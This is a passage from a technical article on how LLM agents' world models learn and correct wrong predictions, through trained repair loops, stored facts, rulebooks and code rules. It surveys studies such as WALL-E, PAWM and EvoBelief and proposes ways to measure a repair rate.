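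An agent's own actions can be poor training data too. In ALFWorld, 43.2 percent of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's actions were invalid, so many of its recorded steps did nothing. To deal with this, RWML trains another model on a tenth of the data, then discards most of the remaining examples that this model predicts correctly. Without this filtering, the agent's success rate on ALFWorld was only 2.9 percent. With scripted actions that were all valid, skipping the filtering no longer caused a large drop. Training recordings should include some failed actions, as an audit should, but not so many that "nothing happens" becomes the easiest answer.

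### Common sense or the rules of one environment

These methods correct predictions about the environment in the recordings. If they also corrected common sense, the improvement should carry over to other environments.

The gains from this training carry over to new rooms. On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, reinforcement learning alone reached 79.2 percent success, and RWML followed by reinforcement learning reached 90.1 percent. Early Experience raised the Llama model's success there from 63.3 to 78.1 percent. Agents succeeded about as often in Li and colleagues' world model as in the real environment, even with new layouts and types of room. The models must have learned something more general than a map of each house. But the new rooms follow the same rules as the old ones, so these tests can't show whether the models understand kitchens better in general or only ALFWorld.

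Transfer to harder puzzles was limited. An agent trained with SPA on small Sokoban boards with one box solved 0.9 percent of larger boards with two boxes, compared with 0.1 percent for the baseline. Prediction training on a small frozen lake helped later reinforcement learning on a larger one, but less than prediction training on the larger lake did.

Training on Sokoban did not help the agent on the frozen lake, where it succeeded 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 17.2 percent for the untrained model. The two games have different rules and require largely different skills.

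The best evidence that models learn something more general comes from *From Word to World*. Li and colleagues trained models on 1,000 trajectories from each of several environments and compared them with models trained on 1,000 from one. The mixed models predicted better, especially in TextWorld and WebShop, though not in StableToolBench. Li and colleagues suggest that the mixed models reused physical and other rules shared between environments. But these models also saw several times as much data, and an online shop shares hardly any physics with a kitchen. They may instead have improved at general skills such as keeping track of a long conversation.

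The evidence suggests that prediction training mostly teaches the rules of one environment. That may be all a planner needs. If the agent will only work in VirtualHome, learning that DROP leaves the apple outside the bin fixes the problem, though the same prediction could be wrong in AI2-THOR.

The audit's paired prompts, which differ only in the stated rule about dropping, can test for this after training. A model that follows the stated rule in both prompts can still adapt to another house. If the model puts the apple beside the bin both times, training has only replaced one fixed assumption with another, and the builder should use that version only in the environment it was trained in.

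## Correcting predictions from feedback without retraining

Training M on recordings takes thousands of examples and access to the model's parameters, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models. A planner can instead write down what M got wrong and use the note next time. A note can take effect after a single failure, and a person can read, correct or delete it.

### The repair loop

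Systems that work this way repeat six steps:

1. *Predict*: M predicts the result of an action, and the planner keeps the prediction.
2. *Act*: the agent carries out the action.
3. *Compare*: a program or a language model checks the prediction against what happened.
4. *Find the cause*: the planner looks for the belief that led to the mismatch.
5. *Store*: it saves a correction as a fact, a rule, a link in a graph or a piece of code.
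6. *Use*: it adds the correction to M's prompt, or a program applies the correction to M's answer.

In the apple chore, the simulator's record shows that M's prediction about DROP was wrong, but not why. DROP may never put anything in a container, or the bin may have been shut. To find out, the agent can pick up the apple and try PUTIN from the same spot. If PUTIN works, the bin was open and the mistake was about DROP.

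The wording of the correction determines where it helps:

| Stored correction | Throwing away another apple | Putting a banana in an open box | Freeing a hand to use a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The apple is on the floor." | Uses DROP again | Uses DROP | Works |
| "Dropping an apple doesn't put it in the bin." | Uses PUTIN | Uses DROP | Works |
| "DROP only empties the hand. PUTIN puts an object in an open container." | Uses PUTIN | Uses PUTIN | Works |
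| "DROP fails." | Uses PUTIN | Uses PUTIN | Rules out dropping anything |

The note "DROP fails" is overgeneral, but it would pass a test on the apple chore alone. It is also hard to correct, because the planner stops trying DROP and so never sees it succeed. The builder should test each correction on a chore where the old action is the right one. The note should also name the simulator it applies to.

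### Facts from the last attempt

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) describes LWM-Planner, a system that stores short facts such as "(1,0) is a hole". After each attempt at a task, a language model reads what happened and lists new facts that would have led to better predictions. The system adds these facts to the prompts that propose actions, predict results and estimate how good a state is.

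The system looks three steps ahead with up to four actions at each, which can take 84 predictions for one real action. It scores an action as:

score = predicted reward − 0.02 + 0.99 × estimated value of the next state

On a frozen lake, falling into a hole ends the attempt with a reward of −1. Suppose M contains no information about the square below and values it at 0.5. Moving down then scores about 0.48. Once M includes the fact that the square is a hole, the same move scores −1.02, and the planner chooses a different one.

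Before storing a fact, LWM-Planner is supposed to replay the attempt with the fact in the prompt and keep it only if M's next-step predictions improve. Holt and colleagues describe this as a hindsight check within the model, not a test against the truth. The error it measures may cover the reward, the end of the attempt or the next observation, and this choice can change which facts are kept. In the apple chore, "DROP fails" and the correct rule both lead M to predict no reward, so a check on rewards would accept both. A check on the state would reject "DROP fails", because that fact would lead M to predict that the apple is still in the agent's hand.

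The published scores can't show whether the check helps, because an earlier version of the paper, *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), reports the same scores on a different scale and doesn't describe the check.

The table shows the total reward each agent earned in 300 steps, averaged over ten runs. CrafterMini is a small game about collecting materials and making tools. The last three columns are single household tasks from ALFWorld.

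| Agent | Frozen lake | CrafterMini | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and search (LWM-Planner) | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
| Facts, no search | 20.2 | 149.7 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| General lessons, no search (Reflexion) | −61.1 | 87.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Search, no facts (Tree-of-Thought) | −56.2 | 51.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Neither (ReAct) | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |

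On the frozen lake and in CrafterMini, most of the improvement seems to come from the facts. In two of the three household tasks, though, the agent with facts but no search did worse than the agent with neither. Facts helped again in a larger test of 134 household tasks, with one run each, where the normalised success rate was 46.9 percent with neither, 68.1 percent with facts and 71.5 percent with facts and search. Results for single tasks are evidently unstable, since on Task A, which is also in this larger set, the agent with facts earned 20 and the agent without them 5, the reverse of their order in the table.

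The frozen lake also tests something slightly different from common sense. General knowledge doesn't include where the holes are on a particular board, so the facts add missing information rather than correct false information.

### A rulebook that the agent rewrites

An agent can reuse a game's rules on the next board, where facts about the last board's holes no longer help. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built an agent called CEL that starts a game knowing only which actions it may take. It keeps a rulebook about how the game works and a playbook of strategy advice. To choose a move, it uses the rulebook to predict the next step for each action. It revises the rulebook once every five attempts.

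The language model was Qwen3-4B, and the agent earned a reward only for winning. Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 32 layouts of each game, with eight attempts per layout. It won 54 percent of Minesweeper games, 97 percent of frozen lake games and 84 percent of one-box Sokoban puzzles. The untrained model, when given the true rules, won 26 percent of Minesweeper games and 79 percent of frozen lake games.

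CEL also updates the model's parameters with reinforcement learning, so those scores don't measure the rulebook alone. In Minesweeper, a version that trained without a rulebook barely improved. A version that never revised its initial rules improved at first and then got worse, which suggests that those rules contained mistakes or gaps.

In a test closer to correction without retraining, Wang and colleagues had the model trained on the frozen lake play Minesweeper with its parameters fixed, so it could learn only by revising its rulebook and playbook. It reached 46.9 percent. Because the model had already practised reasoning about another game, its improvement during this test is better evidence that these notes help than the comparison with 26 percent is.

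### Rules that overrule the model

Because a language model may overlook a rule in its prompt, *WALL-E* also turns its rules into code, whose output can replace M's prediction when the two disagree. To find the rules, a program compares M's predictions with a real attempt. A language model then writes rules that explain the attempt, revises older rules that conflict with it and translates them all into code. One rule learned in Minecraft was that mining fails if the tool is wrong for the material.

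The program runs every rule on the recorded transitions and discards any that makes a wrong prediction. From the rest, it picks a set that maximises:

wrong predictions corrected − λ × number of rules

Because λ is very small, the size of the set matters mainly when two sets correct the same mistakes. This filter would remove "DROP fails" once the recordings included a successful drop. When a rule predicts a failure, the code also returns an explanation and a suggestion, which the planner uses to revise its plan.

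The Minecraft test used 24 tasks, four at each of six difficulty levels. The rules and the agent's success both stabilized after about four rounds of learning.

| World model | Where the system used the learned rules | Average success | Success at gold level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 37% | 22% |
| Language model | Nowhere | 38% | 19% |
| None | In the agent | 61% | 33% |
| Language model | In the world model | 69% | 69% |
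| Language model | In both | 67% | 62% |

Adding predictions without learned rules raised success by only one point. The rules helped a great deal even when the agent used them directly, without making predictions. Moving them into the world model added eight points, but six of those came from the four gold-level tasks, so the evidence that correcting the world model works better than advising the agent is limited.

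The rules eventually corrected 87 percent of M's wrong predictions about crafting, 91 percent about fighting, 96 percent about mining and 100 percent about gathering. These figures were measured during training, when the program chooses rules because they correct such mistakes, so testing on new transitions would give a fairer figure. In ALFWorld, the agent reached a 95 percent success rate on 134 tasks after six rounds, matching the best earlier system in the comparison.

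*WALL-E* would probably miss the mistake about DROP. It checks only whether an action succeeded or failed as predicted, because complete states contain random details that are hard to predict. M predicts that DROP will succeed, and VirtualHome reports no error, so there would be no mismatch for the agent to learn from. Also comparing the facts in the goal, such as INSIDE(apple, bin), would fix this.

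WorldCoder, a 2024 agent that *WALL-E* cites, builds its whole world model as code while interacting with the environment. Repairing one line of such a program can break predictions that were right, so the builder should rerun the program on every stored transition after each change. It also helps to keep several versions until the evidence distinguishes between them, as GX-Chen and colleagues did with rules for the blicket detector.

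### A graph of requirements

*WALL-E 2.0* adds a graph of what each item or action needs, because separate rules don't show how one requirement leads to another. If the agent can never make an item without two units of wood, the system adds a link from wood to that item, labeled "require 2". A second graph records where the agent has seen things, such as which objects are in which room.

Making tea requires hot water, and getting hot water requires a full kettle. A planner can follow these links backwards and find that it should fill the kettle first. But one false link can spoil every plan that depends on it.

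Some requirements are hard to discover from failures. If the agent always happens to have wood, it won't learn that wood is necessary until it makes an attempt with everything except wood. Language models may not try this test. In the experiments with the blicket detector, most models had more trouble when several objects were needed together, and a graph of requirements consists mostly of such combinations.

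*WALL-E 2.0* reports 98 percent success in ALFWorld after four rounds. In Mars, a game similar to Minecraft, its agent's success rate was 16 to 52 points higher than those of other agents. These scores reflect the rules and both graphs together, so they don't show how much the graph of requirements contributed.

### Warnings before a mistake

The systems described so far store past errors and leave M to work out when they are relevant. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, PAWM, to do this. When the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposes an action, PAWM either lets it pass or describes the failure it expects, and Claude can then choose again. The agent is not retrained, but PAWM is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the agent's mistakes.

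To produce PAWM's training data, Claude attempted each training task three times, which gave about 2,100 attempts in ScienceWorld and 1,900 on copies of websites. A language model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, found where they diverged and wrote a warning for that step. PAWM first learned to reproduce these warnings. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether Claude completed the task.

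| Help given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ScienceWorld (271 tasks) | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Predicted next observation at every step | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Record of a similar task it had solved | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Warnings, after supervised training | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Warnings, after reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 80.4% |

Predictions of the next observation helped very little. Builders who can't train a model can look up a past success and add it to the prompt (third row). In ScienceWorld, this did almost as well as the warnings from supervised training, but it barely helped on the websites.

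### Correcting a belief or trying again

An agent may succeed after a failure just because it gets another attempt. In the study of PAWM, Claude solved 66.8 percent of the ScienceWorld tasks in at least one of three runs without help. With warnings, it solved 78.9 percent in a single run, so the warnings helped more than two extra attempts. On the websites, three unaided attempts did about as well as one with warnings (80.0 and 80.4 percent). The warnings would still be preferable where a failed attempt does damage.

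Retrying without a memory can be useless. On one frozen-lake board, ReAct made 83 attempts in 150 steps, kept falling into the same two holes, and never reached the goal. LWM-Planner fell into four different holes on the same board and reached the goal on its fifth attempt.

To find out whether an agent has corrected its belief or is only retrying, the builder can reset the house, clear the record of recent steps and keep only the stored notes. The builder then has M predict, with and without the notes, what happens when a banana is dropped over an open box. If the prediction is right with the notes and wrong without them, the notes have corrected the belief. An agent that only retries will make the old prediction again. Counting the corrected predictions across a whole audit gives the repair rate.

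### Failures with no stated cause

Some environments respond to a failed action with a message such as "Nothing happens". If the action PUTIN fails this way, the bin may be shut, or the agent may be empty-handed or too far away. A language model asked for the reason will usually offer a plausible one, and the planner may store it even if it is wrong.

A better method is to compare the failed attempt with a successful one that differs from it in as few facts as possible. PAWM's training data rely on this comparison, but Claude never succeeded at some of the tasks, so Wang and colleagues gave it the correct guidance and ran those tasks again to obtain successes. The builder of a household planner may likewise have to demonstrate a chore once before the agent can learn why its own attempts fail.

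### False lessons

LWM-Planner's notes on the frozen lake include guesses. After its eighth attempt, it recorded three squares as holes, although it had never stepped on any of them. Such guesses are usually right on a board where about nine squares in ten are holes, but nothing in that attempt could have confirmed them, so it is hard to see how they could have passed the check on predictions. On a board with few holes, similar guesses could make the planner avoid the only safe path.

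CEL's rulebook for Minesweeper contains a contradiction. One line requires a winning board to have no unopened squares, while another correctly requires the player to open only the safe ones. On a board with three mines, the player wins with three squares unopened. An agent that followed the false line would open a mine on its last move. The error seems to have done little harm, since in a published example the agent correctly leaves the mines covered.

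Each note should therefore include the transitions that support it. A program can then separate observations from guesses, and the planner can test a guess before relying on it.

### Notes that are lost or ignored

On the same frozen lake, Reflexion wrote a lesson not to move right from a certain square, then made that move six attempts later. The lesson may have no longer been in memory, rather than the model ignoring it. The memory held only five lessons, so if the agent wrote one after each attempt, newer ones had already replaced it.

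Models sometimes ignore notes they are given. In a test that passed on only warnings of likely failures, Claude kept its original action after 63 percent of the warnings in ScienceWorld and 54 percent on the websites. Some of those warnings may have been wrong, and following more of them wouldn't necessarily have helped. In ScienceWorld, predictions of the next observation changed Claude's action more often than forecasts up to the next subgoal, but improved its success much less.

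Other text in the prompt can also weaken a note's effect on M's prediction, much as the backward stories weakened the effect of GPT-4o's list of causes when the prompt included both. A planner can reduce this risk by putting only the current state, the action and the relevant rule in the prompt. For the few rules that matter most, code that overrides M's predictions is safer, provided the rules are right. To test whether the remaining rules affect M's predictions, the builder can store a deliberately odd rule, such as that a dropped object lands on the nearest shelf, and check whether the prediction changes.

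## Measuring how many errors feedback has repaired

Task success is a poor measure of how many wrong predictions feedback has corrected, because an agent can succeed by avoiding whatever it still predicts wrongly. The agent that had only learned to prefer PUTIN succeeded this way.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared success with understanding in 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players no instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal. They listed the 320 rules that matter for finishing the games, then looked in the public records of play for evidence that the player had understood each one. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, finished all 25 games when it ran with software that preserved more of its reasoning, but the records contained such evidence for only 41.2 percent of the rules. With simpler software it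 finished 12 games, with evidence for 77.5 percent of the rules it could have encountered. The records of the 25 wins may show less of the model's reasoning, so neither the missing evidence nor the wins themselves can establish whether Astra understood the rules.

### Three figures from one experiment

The repair rate starts from an audit that the builder carries out before the agent gets any feedback:

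repair rate = wrong predictions that are right after feedback / all wrong predictions in the audit

repair rate with new objects = wrong predictions that are right after feedback and stay right with new objects / all wrong predictions in the audit

Suppose, as an invented example, that the audit finds 100 wrong predictions.

| Stage | Predictions | Share of the row above | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
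| Wrong in the audit | 100 | – | 100% |
| The agent acts on the prediction | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Feedback shows the cause | 45 | 75% | 45% |
| The prediction is right afterwards | 36 | 80% | 36% |
| It stays right with new objects | 27 | 75% | 27% |

A study could call 80, 36 or 27 percent "the repair rate". The 80 percent (36 of 45 errors) measures only how well the system uses clear feedback. It leaves out the 40 errors that the agent never acted on and the 15 it acted on without learning the cause, as can happen when DROP produces no error message. The builder should report 36 percent as the repair rate and 27 percent as the rate with new objects. The 80 percent is also worth publishing under another name, such as "correction rate after clear feedback".

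The table also helps show what to improve. If M made perfect use of clear feedback, the repair rate would rise from 36 to 45 percent. If the agent instead tested all 100 predictions and the later stages succeeded at the same rates as before, the repair rate would rise to 60 percent.

M might have corrected some of the 36 without feedback, because a language model can answer the same question differently the second time. The builder can check by asking M again without the feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) made this kind of comparison with models that revised flawed responses. On its more natural examples, a large model fixed 70 percent of the problems without feedback and 89 percent with it, while a small model fixed 26 and 53 percent. The large model could therefore have made most of its repairs without feedback. If feedback never prevented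 a repair, it led the large model to fix about 63 percent of the problems it would otherwise have missed, and the small model about 36 percent.

Feedback can also spoil predictions that were right. Suppose the audit included 900 correct predictions, and an overgeneral note such as "DROP fails" makes 2 percent of them wrong. That adds 18 errors, so the total falls from 100 to 82 instead of 64.

### Errors that the agent never tests

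Trying an action can reveal that M wrongly predicted it was possible, but the agent may never try an action that M wrongly rules out. For example, if M wrongly predicts that the agent can't open the fridge while holding an apple, the agent puts the apple down first every time. It completes every chore but never finds out that the extra step was unnecessary.

An overall repair rate can hide differences between kinds of error. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong predictions. In 70 of them it predicts that an impossible action is possible, and in the other 30 it predicts that a possible action is impossible. If feedback corrects 35 of the 70 and one of the 30, the repair rates are 50 percent and about 3 percent, while the overall rate is 36 percent.

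One way to make the agent try more actions is an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for actions it has rarely tried. A simple version is:

bonus = β / √(1 + number of previous tries)

If β is 0.2, the bonus is 0.2 on the first try, 0.1 after three tries and 0.02 after 99. The builder doesn't need to know which predictions are doubtful, but the agent may waste a lot of time. A house with 450 objects and ten possible actions for each has 4,500 combinations to try, and a few of them may break something. The bonus also has no effect if the planner removes every action that M predicts is impossible before the agent chooses.

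An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can earn the reward by repeating actions whose results it already knows, so the reward does not necessarily encourage exploration. Chen and colleagues tested such a reward on Sokoban with Qwen2.5-1.5B. After training, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 50.0 percent of puzzles, compared with 34.0 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69.5 percent when the model learned to predict states before reinforcement learning began. These figures measure how well the agent retained several ways of solving a puzzle, but not whether it tried actions it believed impossible.

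*EvoBelief* uses planned experiments to test predictions, such as whether the fridge opens while the agent is holding an apple. It allows an experiment only if at least two plausible results would lead to different next actions and no established rule already answers the question. It specifies beforehand which results would count for or against the hypothesis. If the required conditions didn't hold during the test, the result counts as neither. When the researchers removed the experiments in a set of grid games, the agent did no better than its initial beliefs allowed, because the crucial rules never gained enough independent support. The experiments use up some of the actions available for the task, so they can lower success at first.

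In a safe test environment, such as a simulator or a system that the builder can restore after a failure, the agent can try things that it shouldn't risk in a real house. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that returns to an earlier state but keeps reusable lessons from the failed attempt. The agent has to separate those lessons from facts that the reset makes false. For example, it should discard "the apple is on the floor" after a reset but keep "DROP only empties the hand".

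The test environment may have different rules from the house, so the agent should confirm an important lesson in the house before relying on it. It makes sense to try many actions in the test environment first, then run planned experiments in the house on the few predictions that affect the plan. For tests that are costly or can't be undone, *EvoBelief* recommends explicit risk limits or human approval.

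### Clear feedback that doesn't change the answer

In the invented example, M still gets nine of the 45 predictions wrong after clear feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied errors that remain after feedback, using questions about maths, science and general knowledge. A model answered each question, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had access to the correct answer, explained what was wrong without revealing that answer. The first model could then try again, for up to ten rounds.

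All five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds. Their accuracy then levelled off below what full use of the feedback would have achieved. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two wrong options even after being told those options were wrong.

Depending on the test, an automatic classifier attributed 63 to 100 percent of the errors Claude still made after feedback to resistance to clear feedback. These percentages leave out the errors that feedback corrected, so they can be high even if Claude accepted most feedback. Suppose feedback corrects 90 of 100 wrong answers, and the model resists it on eight of the other ten. Resistance then explains 80 percent of the remaining errors but only 8 percent of the original ones. The classifier may also have counted some missing knowledge as resistance, because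 a hint about a trivia question is of little use to a model that has never learned the answer.

In one test, which resembles an environment with unfamiliar rules, the models multiplied five-digit numbers that looked ordinary but had to be multiplied in base 16. None got more than 20 percent right after ten rounds, while both versions of Claude were nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication. The feedback was also worse on the base-16 problems, but the models were less accurate than even that feedback allowed.

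Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. It helped to generate 25 answers and discard any that had already failed, but not enough to reach the target. A planner could similarly reject a prediction that the environment has already contradicted for the same state and action.

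These experiments used question answering and models from 2025, so they don't show how often a current planner would resist feedback. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents acting in simulated surroundings can keep their earlier beliefs despite contrary observations. Its remedy is a version of the repair loop in which the agent explicitly updates the belief.

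### Minecraft with altered recipes

Changing an environment's rules can show whether an agent learns from what happens or relies on its training. In Minecraft, players follow recipes to turn materials into tools, and language models have learned many of these recipes from the internet. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) removed some of the recipes' requirements and added others.

The agent ADAM's actions are labeled with letters, so it can't infer what they do from their names. It first tries an action several times while holding every item it has found. A language model predicts which items were necessary, and ADAM checks that those items are enough. It then repeats the action, leaving out a different one of these items each time. If it can still make planks without a crafting table, the table isn't a requirement. Without this step, an agent that always has wood might never learn that it needs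 it.

The table shows how many of 35 actions ADAM learned correctly with different language models.

| Language model | Normal recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on normal recipes | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on normal recipes | 5 | 0 |

Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the normal recipes helped it in the normal game but not in the altered one. GPT-4 Turbo learned all 35 actions in both games. This isn't a repair rate of 100 percent, because nobody recorded what GPT-4 Turbo would have predicted beforehand, and some of the 35 recipes may not have changed.

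ADAM obtained diamonds in all three attempts at the normal game and in two of three with altered recipes. VOYAGER, an agent that relies more on GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft, obtained them in two of three normal games but never got as far as iron tools with the altered recipes. However, Yu and Lu left VOYAGER's recipe error messages in place, and these may have described the old recipes. VOYAGER may therefore have failed because of false feedback rather than an inability to use correct feedback.

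### Rule changes and relapse

A correction can also go out of date. In the grid games from *EvoBelief*, the agent has to find the key that opens a door and lift a box in the next room. After 20 episodes, a different key starts to work without warning. The table compares *EvoBelief* with an agent that uses the same language model but never learns new rules.

| Game | No learned rules, before and after the change | *EvoBelief*, before and after |
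|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0% and 0% | 62% and 95% |
| The door needs a second push with empty hands | 2% and 0% | 78% and 82% |
| Easier comparison game | 48% and 50% | 83% and 78% |

*EvoBelief* dropped the old rule when the key stopped working, then ran new experiments. In the first game, its low score before the change includes the early episodes, when it was still learning the rules.

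In ALFWorld, the same system learned with bread that cooling works only at the open fridge, and confirmed this with lettuce. It then applied the rule to a mug and finished the task in ten decisions, while the agent without learned rules kept trying to cool the mug from across the kitchen. This is good evidence that one correction transfers to new objects, but the study doesn't report what share of all corrected predictions do.

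A relapse is different from a rule change, because the correction is still true but M goes back to its old prediction:

relapse rate = corrected predictions that are later wrong again / corrected predictions

The builder can measure the relapse rate by giving the agent several unrelated chores and then repeating the audit. If six of the 36 corrected predictions are wrong again, the relapse rate is 17 percent and the lasting repair rate is 30 percent.

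Liu and colleagues report a similar result for ARC-AGI-3. With the simpler software, Astra later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had understood (25 percent), compared with 3 to 4 percent for Astra with the fuller software and for three other systems. These figures are only a rough guide to relapse because they include rules the model got right from the start and because the public records differ in how much they show.

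### What a study should report

None of the studies described here appears to report a true repair rate. Liu and colleagues come closest. They found 593 wrong beliefs about the rules in 119 successful runs by language-model agents, and the agents later corrected 451 of them (76 percent). People corrected 11 of 15 (73 percent), but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 89 percent.

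The 76 percent figure probably overstates the repair rate. It covers only beliefs that showed up in the records, so it can miss errors about actions that an agent never tried or mentioned. It also excludes failed runs, where uncorrected errors may have been more common.

The correction rates in *WALL-E* come from its training rounds, not from a separate audit. *EvoBelief* tests predictions on new transitions, but compares the average accuracy of different systems instead of following the same errors before and after feedback. The survey by Li and colleagues groups evaluations into single-step accuracy, consistency over several steps, preservation of agents' behaviour and usefulness to agents. A system could improve on all four without anyone knowing which of its original errors it had corrected.

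A future study should publish at least:

- the number of predictions at every stage of the earlier table, with separate counts for actions that M wrongly calls possible and wrongly calls impossible
- the number of wrong predictions that come right when M answers again without feedback
- the number of right predictions that become wrong after feedback
- results with new objects and new wording, since GLAM coped with invented object names but not with renamed actions
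- results on cases where the old prediction is correct, such as using DROP to free a hand
- the relapse rate after a stated number of other tasks, and the results after a rule change
- task success with and without the corrections.

The audit has to be fairly large. With 100 wrong predictions, a repair rate of 36 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 27 to 46 percent. If M gets 6 percent of transitions wrong, the builder has to check about 1,700 transitions to find 100 errors. Testing more of the actions that M often gets wrong would find them sooner. The builder should then report the repair rate for each type of action, because the overall rate would depend on how often each type was tested.
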